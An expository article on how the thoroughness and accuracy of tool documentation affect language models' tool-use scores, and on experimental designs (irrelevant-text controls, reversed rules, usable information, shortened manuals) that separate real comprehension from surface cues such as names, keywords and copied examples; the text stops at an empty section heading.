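# Tool documentation and language-model performance: comprehension or surface cues

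## What a model is told about a tool

A language model produces only text. To check the weather, search a database or send an email, it needs tools, which are functions, commands or web services that it calls by writing a name and some arguments for other software to run. The model is given a tool's documentation but never the program behind it. The documentation includes a name, a prose description, a structured list of parameters, and sometimes examples or a whole manual. Changing this text usually changes the model's score on tasks that involve using tools.

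The question is whether scores depend on how thorough and accurate the documentation is, and whether a gain shows that the model understood the text or only picked up cues, such as a familiar name or an example to copy. This form of the question goes back to *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (Hsieh, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper shortened real manuals instead of editing them and used the remaining length as a proxy for thoroughness.

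### One call from start to finish

Here is the full documentation of an invented tool that a city library service might offer:

```json
{
  "name": "count_visits",
  "description": "Counts the people who entered a library branch between two dates. Use it for past attendance, not for opening hours. The count includes start_date and stops before end_date. Returns a whole number.",
  "input_schema": {
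    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "branch": {"type": "string"},
      "start_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
      "end_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
    },
    "required": ["branch", "start_date", "end_date"]
  },
  "input_examples": [
    {"branch": "hillside", "start_date": "2026-01-01", "end_date": "2026-02-01"}
  ]
}
```

The four parts are the name, the description (prose on what the tool does and when to use it), the schema (parameter names, their types, and which are required) and one example call. Anthropic's guide for developers building on Claude, *Define tools*, lists the same four parts but makes examples optional.

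The third sentence of the description explains that the range excludes the end date, which is not clear from the name or schema. Someone who wants the figure for March will naturally enter 31 March as the end date, but this tool needs 1 April. Programmers have seen both tools that exclude the end date and plenty that include it, so they can't tell from experience which kind this is.

Suppose a user asks how many people visited the Riverside branch in March 2026. The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that presents tools, runs the model's calls and returns the results. The harness sends the model the question and the documentation for every available tool. In OpenAI's models, according to the company's guide *Function calling*, the documentation goes into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, where it takes up room like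 any other text. It is written there in a syntax the model was trained on. Tool documentation is therefore both a specification and part of the prompt. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of tool descriptions, focuses on this double role.

Next the model either answers directly or picks a tool. If it picks `count_visits`, it writes the tool's name and gives the branch, a start date and an end date as arguments. It can fill in arguments even when it has no basis for the values. In an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a user asks only "What's the weather?" and the model supplies New York as the location. A well-formed call is therefore weak evidence that the model used anything in the description.

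The harness then runs the code and passes the output back. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives the schema and the result but never the implementation. If the model gave 1 April as the end date, the tool returns the count for all of March. If it gave 31 March, the tool returns the count for only the first thirty days. That number is plausible but slightly too low, and nothing in the exchange marks it as wrong. The model then writes its answer or makes another call, and the loop repeats until it stops calling tools.

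A different mistake would have been detected. If the model had written the date in words and the tool had rejected it, the harness could have returned the error message so the model could try again.

### Where the documentation comes from

In the simplest case, one developer writes the tool, its documentation and the harness, but increasingly these have different authors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard proposed by Anthropic, lets servers offer documented tools to AI applications. The application requests a server's list of tools, receives their names, descriptions and schemas, puts them in the model's context, and sends any call back to the server. Anyone can publish a server. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) uses a dataset, *MCPacific*, of 1,328,233 tool specifications, with servers collected from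 17 marketplaces.

The Model Context Protocol specification requires a tool to have a name and a valid schema, but the description is optional. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the protocol also doesn't check whether a description accurately describes the code.

When there are many tools, what a model is told about them can depend on a search as well as on what each tool's author wrote. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup of five servers whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens (word fragments, the units in which models process text) before the conversation starts. One way to reduce this is to withhold most definitions and let the model search tool names and descriptions for the ones it needs.

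### Thoroughness, accuracy, length and style

"Good" documentation may mean several things, and experiments that mix them are hard to interpret. One meaning is thoroughness, or how much of the information a caller needs is in the documentation. OpenAI's guide suggests an "intern test" for this: could a person use the function correctly given only what the model gets? If not, the questions that person would ask show what is missing. For example, an intern given only the name and schema of `count_visits` should ask whether the date range includes the end date.

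Even a carefully written schema would not settle that, because a schema defines which inputs are valid, and both 31 March and 1 April are valid dates. Anthropic makes the same point in its discussion of advanced tool use, using the example of a support-ticket tool whose schema declares the due date to be a string. The schema doesn't specify the date format, whether a user ID looks like "12345" or "USR-12345", or how the escalation level relates to the ticket's priority. These details have to come from prose or examples.

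Hasan and colleagues found an incomplete tool description in a popular server for Yahoo Finance data. It contained no false statements, but it told callers to use either a period or "start and end" without naming the two date parameters or giving their format. In the researchers' scenario, a model asked about one past March requests several years of prices, because the period parameter is the only one it has clear instructions for. A revised description that specifies `start_date`, `end_date` and their format leads to narrower requests.

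Documentation is accurate if what it states is true of the tool. Shi and colleagues compare the functions and effects that a description claims with those the code has. In one of their examples, a tool described as searching local and cloud files searches only local ones. In another, a tool described as a file search deletes the file. They also count vague descriptions ("process local files") and unmentioned side effects, such as a weather tool storing the user's queries, as inconsistencies, but these are gaps in thoroughness rather than accuracy. A false statement gives a model a reason to make the wrong call, while a gap leaves it to guess. If the description of `count_visits` wrongly stated that the count includes `end_date`, the model that followed it most faithfully would perform worst.

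Both kinds of fault are common. Shi and colleagues judged 9.93% of 19,200 description–code pairs inconsistent. An earlier analysis of programming libraries, cited by Huang (2026) in *SPRING-5*, found that for 86.2% of parameters with a usage rule, the rule appeared only in the code.

A longer description is not necessarily more helpful. Three paragraphs on how the library's door sensors work would make the description of `count_visits` much longer without helping anyone choose an end date. The eight words "The count includes start_date and stops before end_date" are enough for that. Thorough descriptions tend to be longer, so length can serve as a rough but fallible proxy for thoroughness. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats completeness and conciseness as separate standards, alongside accuracy and a clear statement of function. Style (tone, layout, confident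 wording) can also vary without changing the stated facts.

Developers' guides tend not to separate the information in a description from its length and wording. Anthropic's *Define tools* calls extremely detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences. An older version of the guide, Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, compares a good description of a stock-price tool with a poor one. The good one adds the currency, the exchanges covered and when to use the tool. It is also several times longer and contains more of the words a user would type. If a model did better with it, any of these differences could be the cause.

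### Routes to a correct call

A model can arrive at the right call in several ways, and only some of them require the content of the description. For the question about Riverside in March, the routes look like this:

| Route | What the model goes by | End date it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Similar tools in its training data | 31 March or 1 April, depending on those tools |
| Name | The words "count" and "visits" | None; it only helps to pick the tool |
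| Keyword overlap | "People" and "branch", in both question and description | None; it only helps to pick the tool |
| Imitation | The January example | 1 April, by copying the pattern |
| Error message | The tool's complaint after a bad call | None; 31 March is a legal value |
| Stated rule | "stops before end_date" | 1 April |

Imitating the example and following the stated rule lead to the same answer here. The answers can differ if the user asks about 10 to 14 March. The rule still gives 15 March, but the example runs from the first of one month to the first of the next, so the model has no pattern to copy directly.

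A model's prior knowledge of tools can help or mislead it. *How tool use works* reports that Anthropic trains its models on the schemas of a handful of common tools, such as a text editor and a command line, and that the models call these more reliably than equivalent custom tools. In one case from Hsieh and colleagues, a model that had seen only example calls wrote the flag `-P`, as in the familiar Linux command `scp`, where the unfamiliar tool needed `--port`.

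Names and keywords mostly affect which tool the model picks. Anthropic's article on advanced tool use lists choosing the wrong tool among the most common failures, especially when names are similar, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites earlier work in which edits to descriptions raised a tool's use more than tenfold. An increase that large shows that wording matters, but not whether the model understood what the tool does.

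Examples are harder to classify. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. Some of that gain may come from copying the samples. But an example can also show something the schema leaves out, such as the format of an ID, and a model that applies that format to new cases has done more than copy.

Error messages let a model correct a bad call. For this reason, MCP has servers return errors, such as a wrong date format, in the tool's result. Huang's benchmark includes two test tools with the same defect in their documentation, which differ only in whether the message rejecting a bad call explains how to proceed. One of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored 11.6 times the ideal number of calls with the explanation and 25 times without it, with each wrong answer counted as 25 calls. A final score can therefore reflect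 what the model learned from the error message rather than from the documentation.

### What a tool-use score measures

A tool-use score depends on the model, the documentation and the harness, yet leaderboards usually list it under the model's name alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to this practice in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro under one harness and 55.4% under another. Part of such a gap can come from how the harness connects to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

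How a model receives text can affect its performance even when the content stays the same. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Opus 4 search for tool definitions, instead of loading them all at the start, raised its accuracy from 49% to 74% on tests with large tool libraries. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models' compliance with banking conduct rules. One model ranked first, at 93.6%, under a harness that added a reviewer, but last, at 82.1%, when it could reach the rules only through search. The exact ranks are uncertain because the intervals of neighbouring models overlap, but the drop in that model's compliance was statistically significant.

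The choice of model still matters. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and found that the range of effects between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and to models of similar strength, where a few points decide the ranking. The two results are compatible because a harness can change the order of closely matched models without making a weak model strong.

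Neither result isolates documentation. Harness comparisons change many things at once, and the main tool-use benchmarks, as Huang notes, hold the documentation fixed and treat it as given. Measuring its contribution takes a comparison in which only the text varies. If S(M, D, H) is the score of model M with documentation D under harness H, then

documentation effect = S(M, D, H) − S(M, D₀, H)

where D₀ leaves out the documentation under test. D₀ is rarely empty, because a model needs at least a name to write a call, and often gets a schema too. The effect therefore depends on how much the name and schema already give away, and on what the model brings from training. For `count_visits` it could be close to zero on questions about which tool to use and large on questions about March. Even a large effect would leave open whether the model had applied the rule about the end date or copied the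 January example.

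## What results would show comprehension rather than surface cues

To tell whether a model applied the rule about end dates or copied the January example, a tester has to change the text in ways that would affect only one of them.

### Three measurements

The first measurement is the documentation effect, S(M, T, D) − S(M, T, D₀), where each score is an average over many tasks and repeated runs. The set of tools, T, now replaces the harness in the notation, and the harness stays fixed. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, reviews how researchers evaluate tools and skills (a skill is a folder of written instructions that a model can load for a task). Zhang calls this kind of difference a total effect because it covers every way that supplying the text changes the outcome, including ways in which the model never uses the instructions. In one of Zhang's hypothetical cases, just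 listing the skills' descriptions in the prompt improves performance on every task, even though the instructions inside the skills are useless.

A comparison of success rates with and without documentation should include all the tasks, whether or not the model opened the documentation. Zhang uses a coin-toss example to show why counting only the runs in which the model opened it can mislead. Suppose a manual has no effect and every run has a 50% chance of success, but the model happens to open the manual in exactly the runs that will succeed. Those runs have a success rate of 100%, compared with 50% for separate runs without the manual, so the manual appears to add 50 points even though its true effect is zero.

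Some of the effect may come from having more text in the prompt, whatever it states. An irrelevant-text control measures this by replacing D with an unrelated or scrambled text R of the same length:

net effect = S(M, T, D) − S(M, T, R)

The raw documentation effect is the net effect plus S(M, T, R) − S(M, T, D₀), the effect of the irrelevant text itself.

The last measurement uses a text D⁻ in which the tester has reversed a rule:

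following rate = calls that match D⁻ ÷ cases where D and D⁻ require different calls

If the tester changed the description of `count_visits` to say that the count includes `end_date`, and removed the January example, a model that follows the description should enter 31 March as the `end_date` for a question about March. Many models might enter 31 March without any description, so the tester should subtract the rate at which they do. The ordinary score is not enough because the tool still works the old way, so the score falls both for a model that follows the reversed text and for one that the text has merely confused.

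### The irrelevant-text control in practice

*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) used an early version of this control. Its program, which was not a language model, played the strategy game *Civilization II* with the help of the official manual. It learned from the results of simulated games which words in the manual went with which situations and moves. With the manual, it won 53.7% of games within 100 steps, compared with 26.1% for the best version without text. With all the manual's words in random positions, it won 40.3%. The raw effect was therefore 27.6 points and the net effect over the scrambled manual was 13.4, so about half of the gain remained when the text no longer stated anything.

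The control addressed the possibility that a program with text features plays better only because its neural network is larger than that of a program without them. A longer prompt does not make a language model larger, but the extra text can still distract it or hint at the kind of task.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compared model-written data-science skills with office-supply guidance of the same length and layout. The pass rates were 67.5% with the real skills, 66.9% with the office-supply text and 68.3% with neither. The 0.6-point difference between the real skills and the office-supply text had a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.4, so there was no sign that the content helped.

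Irrelevant text lowered accuracy more in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), which tested models that see several candidate solutions to a problem before answering. When the candidates were solutions to unrelated problems, accuracy was 16.4 points lower than with no candidates, and 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer in the off-topic text. Accuracy was 4.5 points higher with candidates for the right problem than with off-topic ones, a difference within the margin of error, but still about 12 points lower than with no candidates. A tester who compared only the two kinds of candidates would have recorded a small gain from the relevant ones, even though they lowered accuracy.

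Irrelevant text can also help. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) tested a published skill for Associated Press news style against a placebo of matched length. The placebo gave general advice on news writing but stated none of the graded rules. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 9 of 44 tasks with the placebo and 1 of 44 without it. The researchers think the advice led the model to apply conventions it already knew.

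An off-topic control may thus distract the model and an on-topic one may remind it of what it already knows, so running both gives a range for the net effect. Reminding is less of a problem when the model has no prior knowledge of the material. Chettupalli and Dingari also tested Haiku on generated access logs that followed two invented house conventions. The placebo made almost no difference (12 passes against 11 in 209 tasks), while a text stating the conventions raised Haiku's passes from 0 to 28 in 28 tasks.

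### Usable information

The documentation effect is based on counts of right and wrong calls. A finer measure is how much more probable the documentation makes the right call for a given model. This measure comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which starts with the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. In standard information theory, the messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text does, because unlimited computation could recover it, but a reader who cannot decrypt them learns nothing from them.

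Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of models that the reader is able to use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) over all models f in V

Here X is the text, Y is the right answer, ∅ is an empty input, and f[X](Y) is the probability that model f assigns to Y given X. H_V measures the uncertainty that remains with the best available model, and usable information is how much the text reduces that uncertainty, in bits. Decoding a message raises its usable information, although it adds no information in standard information theory.

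Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, apply the measure to single cases:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

The model g′ is trained with the input and g without it. If the description of `count_visits` raised the probability of 1 April from 0.2 to 0.8, it would be worth two bits for that question, or minus one bit if it lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.1.

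A tool-using model always has the user's request, so the useful question is what documentation D adds to a request Q:

I_V(D → Y | Q) = H_V(Y | Q) − H_V(Y | Q, D)

*Conditional probing* (2021) uses this conditional form so that a text gets no credit for repeating what the baseline already supplies.

Applying this measure to tools requires many tools with different documentation. A text that never varies carries no usable information, because a model trained on enough cases could learn the end-date rule without it. A deployed model isn't retrained between conditions, so the practical substitute is to compare the probabilities that one fixed model gives with and without the text. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) takes the measure in this direction. Usable information can't be negative on average, because V has to include models that ignore the input. The substitute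 lacks this guarantee, since a fixed model may be unable to ignore a bad text, as the off-topic solutions showed.

Usable information measures how useful a text is to a model, and a text can be useful without being understood. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this on a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. When they shuffled the words and trained the model BERT on the shuffled text, the average usable information for sentences that do follow fell only from 1.188 to 1.130 bits. In a hate-speech dataset, posts contained 0.724 bits of usable information about the label, and 0.490 bits remained after the researchers deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words. Similarly, a copied example or a shared keyword would add to the measured usefulness of tool documentation, even if the model didn't understand the documentation.

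The conditional form can remove only cues that the tester has thought of. For example, if the baseline includes the tool's name, the comparison measures only what the rest of the documentation adds.

### What each route predicts

To separate comprehension from the other routes, a tester must change the text in ways that should produce different results depending on which route the model uses. The table assumes that the tester edits only the prose and leaves the example intact, except that shortening may remove anything and renaming replaces the names of the tool and its parameters everywhere.

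| Route | Shortened | Scrambled | Renamed | Paraphrased | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | No change | No change | Worse, if the old name was familiar | No change | Old call stays |
| Keyword matching | Worse if the shared words go | No change | Worse | Worse | Old call stays |
| Example copying | Worse if the example goes | No change | No change | No change | Old call stays |
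| Comprehension | Worse if a rule the task needs goes | Worse | No change | No change | Call changes with the rule |

Reversing a rule and scrambling each separate comprehension from all the other routes. Paraphrasing separates comprehension from keyword matching, but not from prior knowledge or copying, because only keyword matching depends on the exact words. To separate comprehension from copying without a reversal, the tester can delete the rule and keep the example, or ask about 10 to 14 March, for which the January example has no pattern to copy. Renaming can separate prior knowledge from copying, but not from keyword matching, because removing a familiar name makes both prior knowledge and keyword matching less effective.

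Shortening the documentation is the hardest change to interpret. It could lower the score under three of the four routes, depending on what the cut removes. Results from Hsieh and colleagues' shortened manuals can therefore show that something in the missing text mattered, but not which route the model used.

These predictions assume that a model uses only one route, but a real model may combine several. Scrambling may also fail with a strong model, which could rebuild the rule because the words "includes", "start_date", "stops", "before" and "end_date" fit together in only a few sensible ways. A model may also understand a reversed rule but not follow it, because it has reason to think the rule is false.

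Asking a model what it relied on is no substitute for these tests. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models answer simple factual questions after reading a short document, then asked whether each answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. They analysed only runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected. Removing or replacing the document after the answer never changed the report. When the researchers replaced the model's stored internal state for the question and answer with that from another run, the report always changed to match the other run. The report therefore depends on information stored during answering, but the researchers leave open whether this information reflects that the model used the document or only that the document was present. When the document stated that the capital of France is Paris, the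 models attributed "Paris" to the document, although they gave the same answer without it.

### Earlier tests of whether models use the text

Researchers studying reading comprehension faced the same problem before those studying tool documentation. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on popular tests after making either the question or the passage useless, by assigning questions at random or replacing the passage with random words that still contained the possible answers. Models with only the passage scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks. In a test on children's books, one model filled in missing verbs better without the passage (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). Scores on the SQuAD test depended much more on having both parts. A model with both scored 79.1 on a measure of overlap with the right answer, compared with 4.0 with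 only the question and 14.8 with only the passage.

For tools, the question-only baseline gives the model the user's request without the documentation, and the passage-only baseline gives it the documentation without the request. The passage-only baseline would reveal whether a test's correct call is just the example in the documentation.

With newer models, too, the question-only score depends heavily on the test. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), four OLMo models without the passage answered 2% to 6% of questions correctly on SQuAD's first version, but 36% to 61% on BoolQ, where guessing yes or no would get about half right. *FutureBench* (2026) first asks each model every question without a passage, then treats each question as known or unknown for that model.

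Prompts can also work without the model using their content. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some described the task, some were misleading and described a different task, and some included an irrelevant remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for stock. With a few training examples, models learned as fast from the irrelevant prompts as from the proper instructions, and often did as well with the misleading ones. Without any examples, one model, T0++, scored 78% when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. It would have scored 52.7% if it had done what the prompt asked. In the table's terms, its answer stayed the same when the instruction changed.

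Webson and Pavlick found that some kinds of prompt did consistently worse, especially those that joined the two sentences with no other text. They take this as evidence against the possibility that the models understood the prompts but ignored them altogether. They also found one sign of improvement in T0++, the model with the most instruction training. When given no examples, it was the only model whose scores differed significantly between proper instructions and every other kind of prompt.

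In later results, models were much more sensitive to content. Afendulev and colleagues told their models to trust a relevant document over their own knowledge. When the document stated that the capital of France is Tokyo, the models answered "Tokyo". In at least 92% of runs with such false documents, the models gave both the document's answer and the expected report. Haiku's success with the invented log conventions likewise depended on a text that stated them. Yet the data-science skills did no better than advice on office supplies. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. Webson and Pavlick's models could learn the task from examples, and the data-science models already passed about two-thirds of their tasks without help, but a model can't guess a house convention. A test that a model can pass without the text provides little evidence about whether it can understand the text.

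### Comparing two models

The same point affects comparisons between models. All the figures in this example are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score without documentation | 40% | 70% |
| Score with irrelevant text of the same length | 45% | 66% |
| Score with documentation | 75% | 78% |
| Raw effect | 35 points | 8 points |
| Net effect | 30 points | 12 points |
| Headroom-adjusted effect | 58% | 27% |

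Headroom is the room left for documentation to raise a score. The adjusted effect divides the raw effect by it:

headroom-adjusted effect = (S(M, T, D) − S(M, T, D₀)) ÷ (1 − S(M, T, D₀))

Model A gains 35 of a possible 60 points from the documentation, and model B gains 8 of a possible 30. A's raw gain is more than four times B's, but as a share of the possible gain, it is about twice B's.

Even the adjusted figures do not show that A reads better. The tasks that B fails without help may be the hardest, and no documentation would help it solve them. A small average gain can also hide larger gains and losses. B's 8 points could come from solving 8 more tasks in every hundred, or from solving 20 more and failing 12 that it solved without the documentation. The second pattern would mean that B makes considerable use of the text and is sometimes misled by it.

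Which model looks stronger depends on the documentation. B leads by 30 points without documentation and by 3 points with it. If a fuller manual raised A to 84% and B to 81%, A would lead. Each ranking would be correct for the documentation provided, but would not rank the models independently of it.

Researchers can control for documentation by holding it fixed or by varying it. Holding it fixed means giving every model the same text. This is fair in one sense, but the result applies only to that text, which may suit one model's training better than another's. Varying it means testing every model with every text and checking whether their ranking changes. This takes more runs, but only this method shows whether the ranking depends on the documentation.

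To adjust, a tester gives each model its own baseline. The headroom formula does this crudely, with one number per model. Following *FutureBench*, a tester could instead sort tasks by whether each model succeeds without the documentation, then report separately how many results change from failure to success when the documentation is added and how many change from success to failure. Some results would change in each direction by chance, so each task would need repeated runs.

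### Whether correct use is all there is to comprehension

All these tests judge comprehension by a model's behavior. One view is that behavior is all there is to judge. If a model makes the correct tool call for new dates and under new wording, and changes its call when the rule changes, then it understands the rule, and asking whether it "really" does makes no sense. People, after all, judge one another's understanding in much the same way.

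*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that questions that test a person's understanding may not test a model's. An exam can test a person's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A model's mistakes may follow no such pattern, so it can answer the same questions correctly without understanding the concept. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the villages that were supposedly only façades.

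One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When asked whether something was an example, they answered wrongly about 27% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

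These results rule out restating the documentation as a test of comprehension, but they are consistent with the stricter view that comprehension is correct use. That view also implies that a model lacks the concept of a rhyme scheme if it defines one and then writes lines that don't rhyme, because it has failed a test of use.

Another question is how many correct uses are enough to show comprehension. Mancoridis and colleagues required models to give a correct definition and several correct classifications, then asked them ten more questions about the same concept. Requiring more correct classifications only modestly improved performance on those ten questions. A few successes are therefore weaker evidence of comprehension in a model than in a person.

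It is less clear how far this applies to current models, since all seven models are now out of date. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) looked for a similar gap between recognising what a character knows or believes and applying it. The gap was 21.0 to 71.9 points on one benchmark but −0.8 to 8.5 on another. Prompting could close part of it, which suggests that the models had the ability but failed to use it.

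The human standard also varies with test conditions. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), people did well on a comprehension test when they could look back at the text. When they couldn't easily reread it, their accuracy fell below GPT-4's, while the newer model o1 made no mistakes.

A tester who accepts that comprehension is correct use can still ask for more varied cases from a model than from a person. For `count_visits`, these would include single days, leap-year Februaries and ranges that cross New Year, as well as whole months. The tester would also word the rule in several ways and reverse it in some trials.

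## Shortening real manuals without editing them

Hsieh and colleagues shortened real manuals to test whether models comprehend documentation. They used two OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-002, which newer models replaced long ago, so the scores are weak evidence of what models can do now. The method is still relevant because it cuts the original text short without rewriting it. When researchers rewrite documentation before a test, a gain may come from their rewriting.

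### The LLM-Cloud benchmark

The test needed tools that had real manuals but were new to the models. The researchers took 200 commands from Google Cloud's command-line toolkit, which developers use to rent and manage computing services, and renamed them. For example, `gcloud compute create NAME`, which creates a virtual machine, became `llmvm compute make NAME`. The commands kept their functions, so the researchers could document the new toolkit, LLM-Cloud, by making the same name changes in Google's own manuals and examples.

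The researchers copied the manual pages from the web and removed the HTML code, but deliberately left in unrelated content such as terms and hyperlinks. The 200 manuals together were too long for one prompt, so the researchers used TF-IDF to retrieve ten for each question. TF-IDF is a keyword search that ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rarer words more weight. They cut the retrieved text to at most 600 words.

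The benchmark has 50 questions, each requiring at least two commands. The score, F1, combines precision P, the share of the model's commands that are correct, with recall R, the share of the required commands that the model wrote:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

One question asks for a transcript of a video. The correct answer has three commands, which convert the video to audio, upload the audio and start speech recognition. If a model writes two commands and only the conversion is correct, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. The reported score is the average over all 50 questions.

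### What the manuals added

In this table, "examples" means 5, 10 or 15 sample questions with their commands.

| | gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation, no examples | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Examples only (best average) | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Documentation only | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Documentation and examples | 0.42 to 0.44 | 0.35 |

Documentation alone raised F1 by 0.32 for gpt-3.5-turbo and 0.35 for text-davinci-002, which is 37% and 36% of the headroom. Examples alone raised it much less, and the researchers point out that a few examples cannot cover 200 commands. Adding examples to the documentation lowered the averages slightly, but the drop was about as large as the usual variation in scores.

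One of their cases suggests that the manuals supplied more than command names. The task involved sending messages to a topic, which had to exist first. Given the manuals and no examples, the model included the step to create the topic.

Documentation mattered much less on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with seven tools. The score rose only from 78.25% to 79.91%, about 8% of the possible gain. A description probably adds little to a tool name like "Text Detector". The researchers had also edited this documentation to warn against using the image-captioning tool unless necessary, because they found it was often inaccurate.

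The largest gain was on NLVRv2, where a model writes a short program from 20 vision functions to judge whether a statement about two photographs is true. The score was 0% with neither documentation nor worked solutions, 63.4% with documentation alone, and 66.5% with four worked solutions alone. But the researchers wrote this documentation themselves, and it contains sample calls such as `VQA(image=IMAGE1, question='What color is the car?')`. One entry shows a correct and an incorrect usage side by side. "Zero-shot" in this paper therefore means without worked solutions to whole tasks, and the 63.4% includes whatever the model gained from the sample calls.

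### Keeping the first n words

Hsieh and colleagues then varied how much of the LLM-Cloud manuals the models received. They wanted to test comprehension of realistic documentation, so they chose not to engineer or curate the content. *EASYTOOL* (2024) later argued the opposite, that tool documentation is full of redundant material such as URLs and IDs and that models do better with a concise version. That may be good advice for developers, but a test that uses condensed manuals partly measures the judgement of whoever decided what the model needs to know.

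Hsieh and colleagues avoided such decisions by keeping the first *n* words of the text and treating *n* as a proxy for its thoroughness and quality. Both models' scores rose as *n* increased to 600 words, then fell. The researchers took the rise as support for their hypothesis that models can comprehend and use documentation. They attributed the fall to models' difficulty with long texts, which they expected later models to overcome.

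A longer cut contains different kinds of text as well as more text, which is a problem for this proxy. The 2026 version of Google Cloud's manual for *gcloud compute instances create*, the kind of manual they used, starts with the command's name and a synopsis that lists its many flags (optional settings such as `--zone`) without explaining them. A short description and five example commands follow, ending at roughly word 330. The manual explains the flags only after that, mostly in alphabetical order.

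The first 150 words of this manual contain little more than the list of flags. The next 180 add the examples, and the 270 after that explain the flags from `--accelerator` to about `--boot-disk-size`. A model given only these 600 words would not learn that the machine type defaults to `n1-standard-1`. If scores rose most between 150 and 330 words, the model might simply be copying the examples.

The paper also does not specify whether the 600-word limit applied to each of the ten manuals or to all ten together. Ten manuals of 600 words each would probably have been too long for these models. If the limit applied to the total, a longer text would often have covered more commands rather than described the same command more fully.

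### Other explanations for the gains

The keyword search may account for part of the difference between having documentation and having none. A model with documentation chose among ten commands that the search had already matched to the question, whereas a model without it had to come up with the right command out of 200. Giving a model only the names of those ten commands would show how much the search contributed.

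Prior knowledge may also have helped, because the new names stay close to the old ones. Three of the five sample answers printed in the paper contain `create` in Google's version. After the renaming, two of those have `make` and one still has `create`. Words such as `deploy` and `update` did not change. The name `ffmpeg` also stayed the same. It is a widely used program that does the conversion in the transcript question, so a model could get that command right without a manual. A model that remembered Google's commands might need to learn only that `gcloud` was now `llmcloud` and `create` was usually `make`.

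The results with examples count against this explanation for the two models tested. The examples also showed the new names, yet gpt-3.5-turbo scored only 0.19 when given examples. A newer model that knows Google Cloud better might do well with the same hints, so repeating the test today would require names without those hints.

The scoring could have rewarded copying, depending on when a command counts as a match, which the paper does not define. One correct answer includes the command `llmcloud composer environments make my_env`. If the whole line had to match, a model that wrote `create` instead of `make` would get no credit for this command. If the scoring went word by word, four of the five words would match and F1 for the command would be 0.8, so a model could earn most of the credit by copying words from the synopsis.

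However, copying does not always help. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) tested models that completed code using a library's documentation. When the documentation's examples differed from the task, the models copied usage patterns that were wrong for it. Copying would therefore raise F1 mainly on questions that resemble an example in the manual.

Matching against a reference answer can also penalise a correct response. In the published answer to the transcript question, the conversion command creates `output.wav`, but the next command uploads `test.wav`. A model that used the same file name in both commands would not match this answer exactly.

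Fifty questions are enough to detect the main effect but not to determine the exact shape of the curve. If scores on single questions had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average would be 0.3 ÷ √50, or about 0.04, and the 95% interval would extend about 0.08 either way. A gain of 0.32 is far too large to be chance, but a difference of a few hundredths between two lengths might be. The curve did, however, have the same general shape for both models.

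The experiment also had no control condition with irrelevant text, and it varied the manuals' thoroughness but not their accuracy. Cutting a manual removes true statements without adding false ones, so the experiment did not test whether models follow the manual or their prior knowledge when the two conflict.

### Five other ways to vary a manual

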